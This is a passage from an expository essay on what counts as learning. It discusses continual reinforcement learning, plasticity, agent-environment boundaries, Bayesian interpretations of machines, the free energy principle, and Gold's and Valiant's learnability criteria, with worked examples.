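*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives more careful definitions. An agent is any function that takes a history of actions and observations and returns probabilities for the next action. The definitions start from a chosen *agent basis*, which can be any non-empty set of agents. For a neural network, the basis might contain one agent for each possible setting of the weights. A *learning rule* picks one member of the basis after each history. The basis *generates* an agent if some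 learning rule, by switching among the members, reproduces the agent's behavior in every history that could occur. An agent *sometimes reaches* the basis if there is a possible history after which it behaves like one particular member forever. A *continual learning agent*, relative to a basis, is one that the basis generates and that never reaches it, which means the agent never stops switching among the members.

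This definition involves no reward. Reward enters only when Abel and colleagues define a continual reinforcement learning *problem*, meaning one where all the best-performing agents are continual learning agents. They illustrate it with an environment that has ten versions and a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching between them at each step. There they compare two forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The form that kept adjusting its estimates at the same rate earned more reward on average than the one that adjusted them less and less, as one would expect. So reward helps determine whether continuing to learn is worthwhile, but not whether an agent is doing so.

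But the definition depends heavily on the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. For example, suppose a machine always presses the left button, whatever its input. One possible basis has two members, one that presses left on odd turns and right on even turns, and one that does the opposite. Switching between them on every turn produces the machine's behavior without ever settling on either member, so the machine is a continual learner relative to this basis.

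Abel and colleagues answer that bases are not arbitrary in practice, because engineers choose them according to what they can build. They also conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on some arbitrary point of reference. Their first point is a good answer for a neural network, whose designer can list the weights it might have. It is less helpful for *Paramecium*, since nobody has a list of the behaviours the cell is choosing between.

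Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, instead measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They call this plasticity and define it, for an agent $\lambda$ and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, as

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d}),\quad\text{where}$$

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d}\mathbb{I}\big(O_{a:\min(b,i)};A_i\mid O_{1:a-1},A_{1:i-1}\big).$$

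$O_{a:b}$ stands for the observations from time $a$ to time $b$, and $A_{c:d}$ for the actions from time $c$ to time $d$. Each term in the sum is the amount, usually in bits, by which the observations reduce uncertainty about a single action, given the earlier actions and anything the agent observed before time $a$. Plasticity in a particular environment is above zero exactly when the observations influence at least one of the actions, so the machine that always presses left correctly scores zero.

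But an ordinary thermostat scores very well. If every morning is equally likely to be cold or warm, regardless of the mornings before, the thermostat's output (heat or no heat) carries one bit a day, the maximum for a device with two outputs. It reacts to the temperature without learning anything. Such a device can be called adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because it always responds to the same input in the same way. Abel and colleagues accept this kind of ambiguity in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, and quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

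The paper on plasticity suggests a better measure for this purpose, the influence of the observations on the agent's internal state rather than on its actions. A thermostat that stores nothing would score zero, unlike one that stores a warming rate. This comes close to the psychologists' idea of a change inside the learner. But it still can't distinguish the apple program from its reversed twin, because after one purchase they have moved $p$ by the same amount in opposite directions, so their states carry exactly the same information.

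Plasticity also depends on the choice of environments. In a deterministic environment, the agent's actions fully determine what it observes, and Abel and colleagues show that its plasticity there is zero. A rat in a maze where every turn always leads to the same place would have no plasticity relative to that maze, however well it learned the layout. To find nonzero plasticity, an observer has to include an environment with some uncertainty, such as one that picks between two mazes at random.

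A newer measure, from Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, compares a system's future behaviour with its past. They define *interactivity* as

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour, first from nothing and then with the past behaviour as an input. The score is high when the behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that this measures a capability for continually adapting, though they describe the proposal as speculative. It seems too generous. A music box with a long, irregular tune would score highly once it had played the tune through, because the next performance is hard to describe from scratch but easy to copy from the last one. The music box has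 learned nothing.

Since $K$ is not computable in general, Lewandowski and colleagues use an approximation. They subtract the prediction errors of a predictor that keeps updating from those of a frozen one. The approximation is more clearly about learning, but only because it measures how much learning reduces error, which makes improvement part of the definition again.

### Where does the learner end?

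All of these definitions start with a set of inputs and a set of outputs, so they assume that somebody has already separated the learner from its surroundings. The definitions of agent and environment in the paper on plasticity are symmetrical, so swapping the names of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's *empowerment*, the environment's influence over the agent. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the thermostat or the room is the learner.

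Whether there is a learner at all can also depend on the separation. Suppose the thermostat keeps its estimate on the manufacturer's server instead of in the box on the wall. The box alone never changes, so it isn't a learner, but the box and the server together are.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives the example of programs that play video games, which often shrink each high-resolution screen before passing it to a neural network. One can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program runs the same way in either case. But this choice can change what counts as the best possible policy, because a player with access to the full screen may have better options.

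In Jiang's simplest case, two situations occur equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A learner that can't tell them apart always predicts 0.5. If the step that makes them indistinguishable is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is the correct average. If the step is part of the learner, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong in both. A standard guarantee of the learner's performance is 0.5 in the first case and $-0.5$ in the second, even though the learner has only one available action and so can't choose badly. Jiang shows that one can prove guarantees that don't depend on the boundary between learner and environment, but they require giving up the usual definition of the best policy.

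The boundary affects whether the theorem about gradient descent covers the thermostat, even though the device is the same either way. If a separate sensor works out the warming rate and passes it to the learner, the theorem covers the averaging rule, which is then gradient descent on the squared error. Suppose instead that the learner receives the number of degrees and predicts the minutes. If it predicts 50 minutes and the room takes 60, averaging raises the estimate by 1 minute per degree when the room had to warm by five degrees, but by only 0.5 when it had to warm by ten. Gradient descent with a fixed step would make the change twice as large for ten degrees as for five, because the slope is multiplied by the input. It therefore can't produce the averaging rule from any error function that compares predicted minutes with actual minutes.

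Some boundaries are better than others. Lewandowski and colleagues place the learner inside a larger world with local rules, like Conway's Game of Life, where each square of a grid turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. For a good boundary, they require that the learner's next internal state, or its state a fixed number of steps later, depend only on its present state and its inputs. If direct sunlight could alter the thermostat's stored number, for instance, sunlight would have to count as an input. However, this condition identifies the inputs only after we have chosen the learner. In a world with local rules, any finite region meets the condition if we count its surroundings as inputs, so the condition doesn't determine which region to choose.

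*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is no longer an objective feature of a system. Its alternative starts with how a system processes information that arrives through a sensory mechanism, which already requires a boundary between the inside of the system and the outside. The objection also seems too strong, at least for boundaries. Weighing a suitcase requires deciding whether to include the contents, but that doesn't make weight only a matter of perspective. Choosing a boundary also doesn't require giving the learner a goal.

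## When does a physical system count as learning about the world?

Once we have decided where a system ends and what its inputs are, we can describe how each input changes its state. This doesn't tell us whether the system is learning, because inputs change a paper clip too. Lövdén and colleagues would ask whether the system processes information, a term they didn't define. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) offers a precise test. An observer tries to assign beliefs about some hidden fact to each of the system's states. If those beliefs always change by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities after new data, the observer can consistently treat the system as making inferences about that fact.

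### States as beliefs

Virgo and colleagues define a *machine* as a set $Y$ of states, a set $S$ of inputs and an *update kernel* $\gamma$. The kernel gives the probability $\gamma(y'\mid y,s)$ that a machine in state $y$ will move to state $y'$ when it receives input $s$. If the machine is deterministic, the kernel is an update rule. A machine does not need outputs, unlike the learner $(P,I,U,r)$ of Fong and colleagues.

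The observer supplies the rest. There is a set $H$ of hypotheses about something the machine can't observe directly, and a model $\phi(s\mid h)$, which gives the probability of each input if hypothesis $h$ is true. The *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns every state a probability distribution over the hypotheses, so $\psi(h\mid y)$ is the confidence in $h$ that the observer attributes to a machine in state $y$. When all these sets are finite, the interpretation is *consistent* if

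$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')$$

for every hypothesis $h$ and every transition that can happen, meaning every $y$, $s$ and $y'$ with $\gamma(y'\mid y,s)>0$. The term $\psi_S(s\mid y)=\sum_h\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)$ is the probability of the input $s$ according to the beliefs in state $y$.

Dividing both sides by $\psi_S(s\mid y)$ gives Bayes' rule for the new beliefs $\psi(h\mid y')$. The observer can look up the beliefs for the old state and revise them with Bayes' rule, or let the machine change state and look up the beliefs for the new one, and the answers must agree. If the old beliefs had ruled out the input that arrives, both sides of the original equation are zero and any new beliefs are allowed, and Bayes' rule gives no answer either. A more general version, called Bayesian filtering, lets the hidden fact change between inputs.

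### Two machines that watch a coin

Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts heads and tails. Its state is a pair $(i,j)$, which we can start at $(1,1)$. Each head adds one to $i$ and each tail adds one to $j$. The hypotheses are all the possible biases of the coin, where $h$ is the probability of heads, and the map assigns to $(i,j)$ the probability density proportional to

$$h^{\,i-1}(1-h)^{\,j-1}.$$

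At $(1,1)$ this is a uniform prior, with every bias equally likely. After three heads and one tail the state is $(4,2)$ and the density is $20h^3(1-h)$. The average bias at $(i,j)$ is $i/(i+j)$, so the predicted probability of heads is 4/6. If the next toss is a head, the machine only adds one to its first number, which moves it to $(5,2)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $h$ and rescales it, which gives a density proportional to $h^4(1-h)$, the same density the map assigns to $(5,2)$.

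Another of their machines stores just the difference $k$ between the number of heads and the number of tails. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, and the machine starts at $k=0$ with equal confidence in each. A head is twice as likely under the 2/3 hypothesis, so it doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis, and a tail halves them. The odds are therefore always $2^k$ to 1. After the same three heads and one tail, $k$ is 2 and the odds are 4 to 1, so the machine gives 0.8 to the 2/3 bias. It predicts heads with probability

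$$0.8\times\tfrac23+0.2\times\tfrac13=0.6.$$

If a head follows, Bayes' rule raises 0.8 to $0.8\times\frac23\div0.6=\frac89$, which matches odds of 8 to 1 at $k=3$.

This difference machine has other consistent interpretations. With biases of 0.75 and 0.25, which Virgo and colleagues use, a difference of 2 means odds of 9 to 1 and a prediction of 0.7. But the two biases must add up to one, because a head followed by a tail returns the machine to its earlier state and so must leave the beliefs unchanged. An observer also can't treat the machine as estimating an unknown bias from a uniform prior. The machine is in the same state after two heads as after three heads and one tail, but the prediction would have to be 3/4 in the first case and 4/6 in the second.

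The difference machine's interpretation also applies to the counting machine, because $i - j$ can be calculated from the counting machine's state $(i,j)$. State $(4,2)$ therefore gives heads a probability of 4/6 under one interpretation and 0.6 under another, and both interpretations are consistent.

### What passes the test

The learning thermostat, with its averaging rule, passes. Suppose the observer's model is that the true warming rate drifts between mornings with variance 1 and each measurement has an error with variance 2, both normally distributed. The map assigns to a stored number $k$ a normal distribution with mean $k$ and variance 1. On the morning when the estimate was 10 and the measurement 12, the drift had raised the estimate's variance to 2, equal to the measurement's. Bayes' rule therefore puts the new mean halfway between them, at 11, and brings the variance back to 1.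 The observer couldn't treat the device as estimating a rate that never changes, because the order of the measurements would then be irrelevant, whereas the averaging rule always gives half the weight to the latest measurement.

None of these interpretations involves a goal, a loss or a reward. The system doesn't need a model of itself either, since the difference machine stores only one whole number, and it doesn't need to improve. A machine that subtracts one for each head and adds one for each tail is just as good a learner, because an observer can assign 0.8 to the state $-2$ instead of 2. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (2026) further supports leaving goals out by showing that Bayesian updating follows from a standard mathematical construction on machines, with no special addition for beliefs.

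The beliefs may also be false, because the consistency condition depends only on the machine's own dynamics and not on what produces its inputs. If the difference machine is fed flips of a fair coin, the difference will eventually reach 7. The machine will then assign more than 99% confidence to a bias of 2/3, even though it has followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

Some systems have a consistent interpretation without learning anything from their inputs. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) studied controllers that contain a model of their environment in the engineering sense, using a version of the test based on what is possible rather than what is probable. The controllers passed, but their beliefs tracked the environment without depending on what they observed. A tide clock's hand likewise follows the tide without sensing any water.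 A definition of learning should therefore at least require the beliefs to depend on the inputs.

This requirement gives "information" a precise meaning, but a paper clip can meet it. Suppose each push bends the clip one degree in the direction of the push, left or right. Its angle is then a difference machine. When the clip is bent two degrees to the right, an observer can consistently treat it as 80% confident that whoever is pushing it favours the right.

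It does exclude many other systems because they have only *trivial* interpretations, in which every state gets the same beliefs. Suppose the difference machine has a faulty memory, so that after any input it has a tiny chance of jumping to any state. The consistency condition must hold for every possible next state, and only its term $\psi(h\mid y')$ depends on the next state, so all the states must have the same beliefs. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such jumps rules out the coin interpretation, because the condition depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are.

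This is a serious limitation, since physical memories make errors. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate Bayesian inference, which would presumably tolerate small errors.

### From reasoner to agent

Whether the clip learns is a separate question from whether anything uses its angle, and use involves goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, hold that a Bayesian reasoner "is not an agent" because it has no goal and takes no actions to achieve one, so they add a goal and actions.

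A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the true state of its surroundings. It consists of hidden states, actions that may influence them, sensor values that give some evidence about them, and a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. Biehl and Virgo consider a machine that produces an output $\omega(m)$ in each state $m$. An observer can interpret it as solving a POMDP if the beliefs $\psi(m)$ update consistently, taking the machine's actions into account, and if

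$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

where $\pi^*(b)$ is the best action for somebody with beliefs $b$. The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

For example, the difference machine could bet on each toss, choosing heads when $k$ is zero or more and tails otherwise. This is optimal if a correct bet earns one point. At $k=2$, a bet on heads earns 0.6 points on average and a bet on tails earns 0.4. If the outputs were swapped, the machine would bet on tails at $k=2$, and it would be optimal for a reward of one point per *wrong* bet. The two cases have different outputs and rewards but the same states, update rule and beliefs.

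The rewards exist only in the interpretation, since the machine never observes them. Its actions must be optimal for the beliefs the observer assigns to it, but they can be disastrous in the real environment. Biehl and Virgo also built a machine from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. It stores the probability of one of two hidden states and switches actions when that probability reaches 0.1188.

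In this account, the observer can check how the beliefs update without choosing a reward function. That becomes harder if the observer sees only behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and ask in which environments and for which goals that behaviour would be optimal. The goal is always to make some success happen at least once. They attribute the environment and the goal together, as a "teleo-environment", and say that the two can't easily be separated.

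In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the goal can even affect how beliefs change. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and moving to room X, and otherwise moves to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A brings another success in room X, and action B brings a first success in room Y. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the system would believe it is probably in room X, which would favour action A. But a second success has no value, so the best action is B. McGregor and colleagues therefore use *value-laden filtering*, which updates the attributed beliefs as if the system had learned that it has not yet succeeded, making it certain that it is in room Y. They also show that, at least for systems without limits on memory or computation, one can always avoid this distortion by redefining the environment so that success happens at most once, and then attributing beliefs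 that update in the ordinary way.

Behaviour alone also does very little to restrict what an observer can attribute to a system. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some teleo-environment. For instance, the machine that always presses the left button behaves in the only optimal way for a world where pressing anything else means permanent failure. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they therefore question whether one could ever distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour, as *Agents and Devices* tried to do.

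### Belief and preference in one quantity

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, combines learning and goals more closely. According to this principle, a system perceives and acts so as to reduce a single number, its *variational free energy*. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on robot behaviour, gives it as

$$\mathcal F=-\log p(\text{data})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x\mid\text{data})\,\|\,p(x\mid\text{data})\big).$$

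Here $x$ is the state of the environment, $p$ is the system's model and $q$ is its current belief. The last term measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule requires, and is zero when the two match. In the earlier coin example, with equal priors on the two biases, the free energy after one head is about 0.75 if the beliefs stay at a half each. It falls to about 0.69 if they move to 2/3 and 1/3, as Bayes' rule requires.

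When changing its beliefs can't reduce free energy any further, a system can still reduce it by acting. The term $-\log p(\text{data})$ is small when the data are what the model predicts, so a system can lower it by bringing about the data it expects. If a thermostat's model gives a high probability to a warm room, the thermostat can reduce free energy by turning on the furnace. In *active inference*, the theory of action based on this principle, such expectations are called "prior preferences" and take the place of desires.

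*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives the formula for turning utilities into probabilities. An outcome with utility $u$ gets probability $e^u/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^u$ over all outcomes. With the tenant's utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for the three possible mornings, a room that is warm at seven gets a probability of about 99.7%. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to making outcomes as predictable as possible under these probabilities.

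This translation is useful, but it doesn't show that learning requires preferences. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare active inference with a similar method that keeps an accurate world model and marks good outcomes with a separate variable. They say that active inference "loses a degree of freedom" because it builds value into the model. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) works within the free energy framework and still divides a system's internal states into beliefs and preferences, which influence each other. If a system takes no actions and its model contains no preferences, reducing free energy is just approximate Bayesian inference.

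The free energy principle also differs in where the beliefs come from. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a map from internal states to probabilities about the outside world, much like the map $\psi$. But in the usual versions of the principle, theorists derive the system's model from its actual environment and assume that the long-run statistics of system and environment stay constant. Biehl and Virgo point out that such a model can't differ from the real environment. This makes it hard to describe the difference machine's false confidence about a fair coin. However, the principle is meant to give each system a single privileged set of beliefs, which leaves the observer with fewer choices.

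### Is learning only in the eye of the observer?

One could object that the learning is in the observers' heads and not in the machine, since one person can treat the counting machine as estimating an unknown bias and another can treat it as choosing between two biases. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's dynamics can't settle which interpretation is correct, though they leave open that the designer's intentions or an evolutionary history might. But they add that an experimenter can test whether a given interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine's states change.

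Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They agree that an observer can decline to interpret a system at all, but say the choice of interpretation is "not arbitrary", because the patterns that make the interpretation possible really are in the system.

I think of notches on a stick as a good comparison.

The stick itself determines whether its notches can serve as a tally, but whether they count sheep or days depends on who cut them. Similarly, the difference machine has a non-trivial interpretation and its faulty twin has none, regardless of the observer. What the machine has learned about depends partly on the observer, but the dynamics rule out most answers, such as two biases that don't add up to 1.

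The harder problem is that some consistent interpretations are pointless. The 2025 paper proves that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within a target set of conditions, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently. This covers both a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and a doorstop, whose "belief" is always that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and don't think we need to take it seriously. They suggest that researchers could reduce the observer's role by studying every possible interpretation at once, or by scoring interpretations numerically. Biologists might also favour interpretations based on an organism's need to stay alive, though that would bring a goal back in.

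Some philosophers would reject the objection altogether. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes interpretationism, the view of Dennett and Donald Davidson that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational. On this view, the fact that a belief depends on interpretation doesn't count against it. But the view needs a standard for suitable interpretations, and McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones. Dennett's own standard was whether the interpretation helps with prediction. Describing the clip as 80% confident doesn't help someone who already knows its angle predict what it will do, whereas it would be very hard to predict a detective's next move without considering what the detective has found out.

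## Does judging whether a learner succeeds bring a goal back in?

The difference machine that watches a fair coin follows Bayes' rule and still becomes almost certain of something false. It is learning in one sense, but we wouldn't say it has learned the coin's bias. Judging whether a learner has succeeded requires a criterion, and learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can achieve, has produced several. E. Mark Gold published the first well-known one in 1967, and Leslie Valiant published another in 1984. Neither requires the learner to have a goal, but both specify what counts as doing well, which might itself amount to a goal.

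### Settling on the right answer

Gold's criterion is called identification in the limit. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) introduces it with a game. A teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind and reveals its members one at a time. After seeing 6, the learner guesses that the set is {6}. After 18, it guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps this guess after 60. The next number is 14, so the learner switches to the even numbers. The teacher can use any order and repeat numbers, but must eventually reveal every member. The teacher never mentions a number outside the set or tells the learner whether a guess is right.

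Gold called the sets languages and their members sentences, partly because children hear many correct sentences but rarely hear incorrect ones labelled as such. In his theory, a learner is any function that maps a finite sequence of data to a guess. It learns a language if, however the teacher orders the data, its guesses are all correct after some point. It learns a class of languages if it learns every language in the class. The learner doesn't have to signal when it has reached the right answer.

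Some large classes are easy to learn. For the class of all finite sets of numbers, the learner can guess the set of numbers it has seen so far. Once every member has appeared, this guess is correct and never changes. We can call this learner the list-keeper.

But Gold proved that no learner can learn a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. One such class contains every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. The proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) constructs data on which any given learner will fail. The learner sees the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses {1}, then 1 and 2 alternately until it guesses {1, 2}, then 1, 2 and 3 in rotation until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. If it gets stuck at some stage, for example by never guessing {1, 2, 3} however long it sees those three numbers, it has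 failed to learn that finite set. If it never gets stuck, the data eventually include every whole number, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever and so never settles on the infinite set.

The theorem covers every possible function, so a better memory or a cleverer strategy wouldn't help. Johnson criticises several cognitive scientists for supposing that it applies only to learners without biases. The difficulty comes from how the languages in the class are related. Dana Angluin later proved that a class is learnable only if each language L in it has a finite "telltale", a set of members of L that do not all belong to any smaller language in the class that is a subset of L. The set of all whole numbers has no telltale in the class above, because any finite sample from it is itself one of the languages.

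Adding one hypothesis can make a class unlearnable. Suppose the teacher's set contains every whole number except one. A learner that always guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen will eventually be right. But if the set might also contain every whole number, no learner can succeed in every case.

### Probably approximately correct

Gold demanded an exact answer but set no deadline. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, allowed small errors but required the learner to be reasonably fast. Informally, he said a machine has learned a program for a task if it acquired the program by any means other than explicit programming. This definition doesn't mention improvement, but his formal one includes a precise standard of accuracy.

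In his original version, a class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm works for every concept in the class and every probability distribution over the positive examples. With probability at least $1-1/h$, the algorithm must produce a rule that accepts no negative examples and rejects at most a fraction $1/h$ of the positive ones. The user can make $h$ as large as they like, but the running time may grow only polynomially in the number of variables, the size of the concept's description and $h$.

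Valiant pointed out that the speed requirement makes a good cipher unlearnable, because anyone who could work out its rule from examples in a reasonable time would have broken it. Under Gold's criterion, which sets no time limit, a codebreaker would have time to try every key.

The usual modern version replaces $h$ with two numbers and allows both kinds of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's hypothesis must be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same distribution. It is then *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. If the class $H$ of hypotheses is finite and contains the truth, a learner that always picks a hypothesis consistent with its data needs only

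$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit this bound to Blumer and colleagues in 1987, and Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, give a short proof. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time has a chance of at most $1-\varepsilon$ of matching one random example. Its chance of matching $m$ independent examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them matches all the data is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The bound on $m$ makes this no greater than $\delta$.

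Suppose a woman suspects that some of ten foods give her a rash, and that she gets one whenever a meal contains at least one of the culprits. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets of culprits, including the empty set. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, she needs

$$m\ge\frac{6.93+3.00}{0.1}=99.3,$$

so she should keep a diary of 100 meals. With probability at least 95%, any set of culprits that fits the whole diary will then be wrong about no more than 10% of her future meals. This assumes that all the meals are independent draws from one distribution. Doubling the number of hypotheses would add only about seven meals to the diary, but halving the permitted error would double its length.

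### What the criteria take as given

Both definitions start with a class of hypotheses, a source of data and a standard of error. Somebody has to choose all three, and different choices can change whether the same learner counts as successful. Suppose oysters are one of the ten foods but the woman never eats them. A learner that changed its mind about oysters every day could still predict all her meals correctly and so meet the PAC criterion, but it would fail Gold's because it would never settle on an answer. A learner that ignored the first million meals, or more than 900 years of data, and then identified the culprits would satisfy Gold's criterion.

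The standard of error also depends on what people care about. The modern PAC definition counts a needless warning and a missed allergy as equally bad, though the woman probably doesn't. Under Valiant's original definition, the learned rule never wrongly answers "yes" but sometimes wrongly answers "no", so its effect depends on what "yes" means. If "yes" means that a meal is safe, the rule never calls a dangerous meal safe. If it means that a meal will cause a rash, the rule never gives a needless warning but sometimes misses a real danger.

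The PAC definition also assumes that the woman will keep eating the same sorts of meals. If she moves abroad, the test conditions will differ from the training conditions. Dey, Geisa and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, propose a generalised learning task that allows for this. They begin with a definition for the ordinary case, in which a learner has learned from $n$ examples if

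$$P[R(h_0)-R(\hat h_n)\ge\varepsilon]\ge1-\delta.$$

The risk $R(h)$ is the average loss of a hypothesis, $h_0$ is the best hypothesis available without data, and $\hat h_n$ is the one the learner chooses after $n$ examples. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest improvement that counts, whereas in the PAC bound it was the largest permitted error. If the woman is wrong about 30% of meals without a diary and 15% with one, she improves by more than 0.1 but still fails the PAC test with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

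After the move, she has the diary from home and notes on perhaps five meals abroad. Dey and colleagues calculate the risk only on meals abroad. To count as having learned from the diary, she has to do better with both sets of notes than with the notes from abroad alone, by at least $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$. The definition doesn't require the two cuisines to be related, though the diary won't help her unless they are.

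The generalised task can include many such tests, each with its own loss and test distribution. The learner should minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal E_t,$$

where $\mathcal E_t$ is its expected error on task $t$ and $w_t$ is the priority of that task.

*Prospective Learning* (2024), by De Silva and colleagues, applies a similar idea to change over time. A prospective learner uses the data so far to produce a sequence of hypotheses, one for each future moment, and is judged by its expected loss over that future. A thermostat of this kind might use its autumn measurements to produce a different warming rate for each morning in January.

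These generalisations make the observer's role easier to see than it is in the PAC definition, where the data can seem to contain their own standard because their source also determines the test. A diary of meals eaten at home doesn't show that the woman is about to move to Japan. Somebody has to add that information and decide how much meals in Japan matter compared with meals on visits home.

### Whose standard is it?

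Researchers often describe the standard for success as the learner's own. For example, *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025), a follow-up paper, says that the "goals of the learner may change over time". But the learner in this framework is only a map from past data to hypotheses, and the definition doesn't give it any goals. Dey and colleagues are more accurate when they explain what happens to their definition "if we happen to only care about a single task", because "we" refers to the theorists.

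The list-keeper supports this view. It copies down the numbers it sees, and nothing inside it represents being correct, settling on an answer, or the set the teacher has in mind. It can't use success as feedback either, because Gold's teacher never says whether a guess is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* likewise treats a learner as just a function from evidence to hypotheses, and says that which hypotheses count as correct "is a matter of the particular application".

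The opposing view is that without the standard, nothing makes these functions learners. One of Gold's "learners" guesses the even numbers whatever it sees, and one of Fong's never changes its parameter. On this view, success separates the interesting functions from the rest, and a method succeeds to the extent that it does what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes the field as "the mathematical embodiment of a normative epistemology", meaning a theory of how people should form beliefs.

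This is a fair description of the theories, but success is a poor test of whether a system is learning. As Johnson points out, a function that always guesses English trivially learns the class that contains only English. It succeeds while ignoring all its data. The function fails on any class of two or more languages, since a constant guess can't be right about more than one. Success over a range of possibilities therefore shows that the learner's guesses depend on its data.

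However, a system that fails may still have learned something. Suppose the teacher's set is all the whole numbers, revealed as 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list-keeper guesses {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3}. Every guess is wrong and it never settles, so it fails by Gold's criterion. But after a thousand steps it has correctly recorded a thousand members of the set, and it would be very odd to say it has learned nothing. Counting it as successful by another standard, such as the number of members it can list, doesn't explain what makes it a learner if that standard was chosen afterwards to fit the system, as with the fact that Scott was born on a Tuesday.

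Success also depends on how we read the output, as with the reversed apple program. A mathematician could define "settling on the wrong answer" as rigorously as Gold defined settling on the right one, and prove theorems about it. People call only settling on the right answer success because they usually want to take an answer at face value.

A success criterion needn't be a goal of the learner, even if people defined it only because they cared about the result. For example, toxicologists define a lethal dose of arsenic by death, an outcome people care about, but that doesn't mean arsenic has a goal.

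### Is truth an end like any other?

Formal learning theory is the branch of philosophy that studies which methods of inquiry reliably lead to the truth. Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly helped to develop it. The theory explicitly treats methods as means to an end, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives "means-ends epistemology" as one of the field's names. Kelly writes on his university page that a procedure is justified by a proof that no other method could do better.

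In a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, an inquirer examines emeralds one at a time and knows that either all of them are green, or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. The natural rule is to keep guessing that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears, and then to guess that the rest are blue. An inquirer who follows this rule always reaches the truth and changes their guess at most once.

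A stranger rule first guesses that the emeralds will turn blue at the 100th. It switches to "all green" if the 100th is green, and once a blue emerald appears, it guesses that the rest are blue. This rule also reaches the truth in every case, so Gold's criterion gives no reason to prefer either rule. But if the first blue emerald is the 150th, the strange rule changes its guess twice. Someone who wants to reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible therefore has a reason to choose the natural rule.

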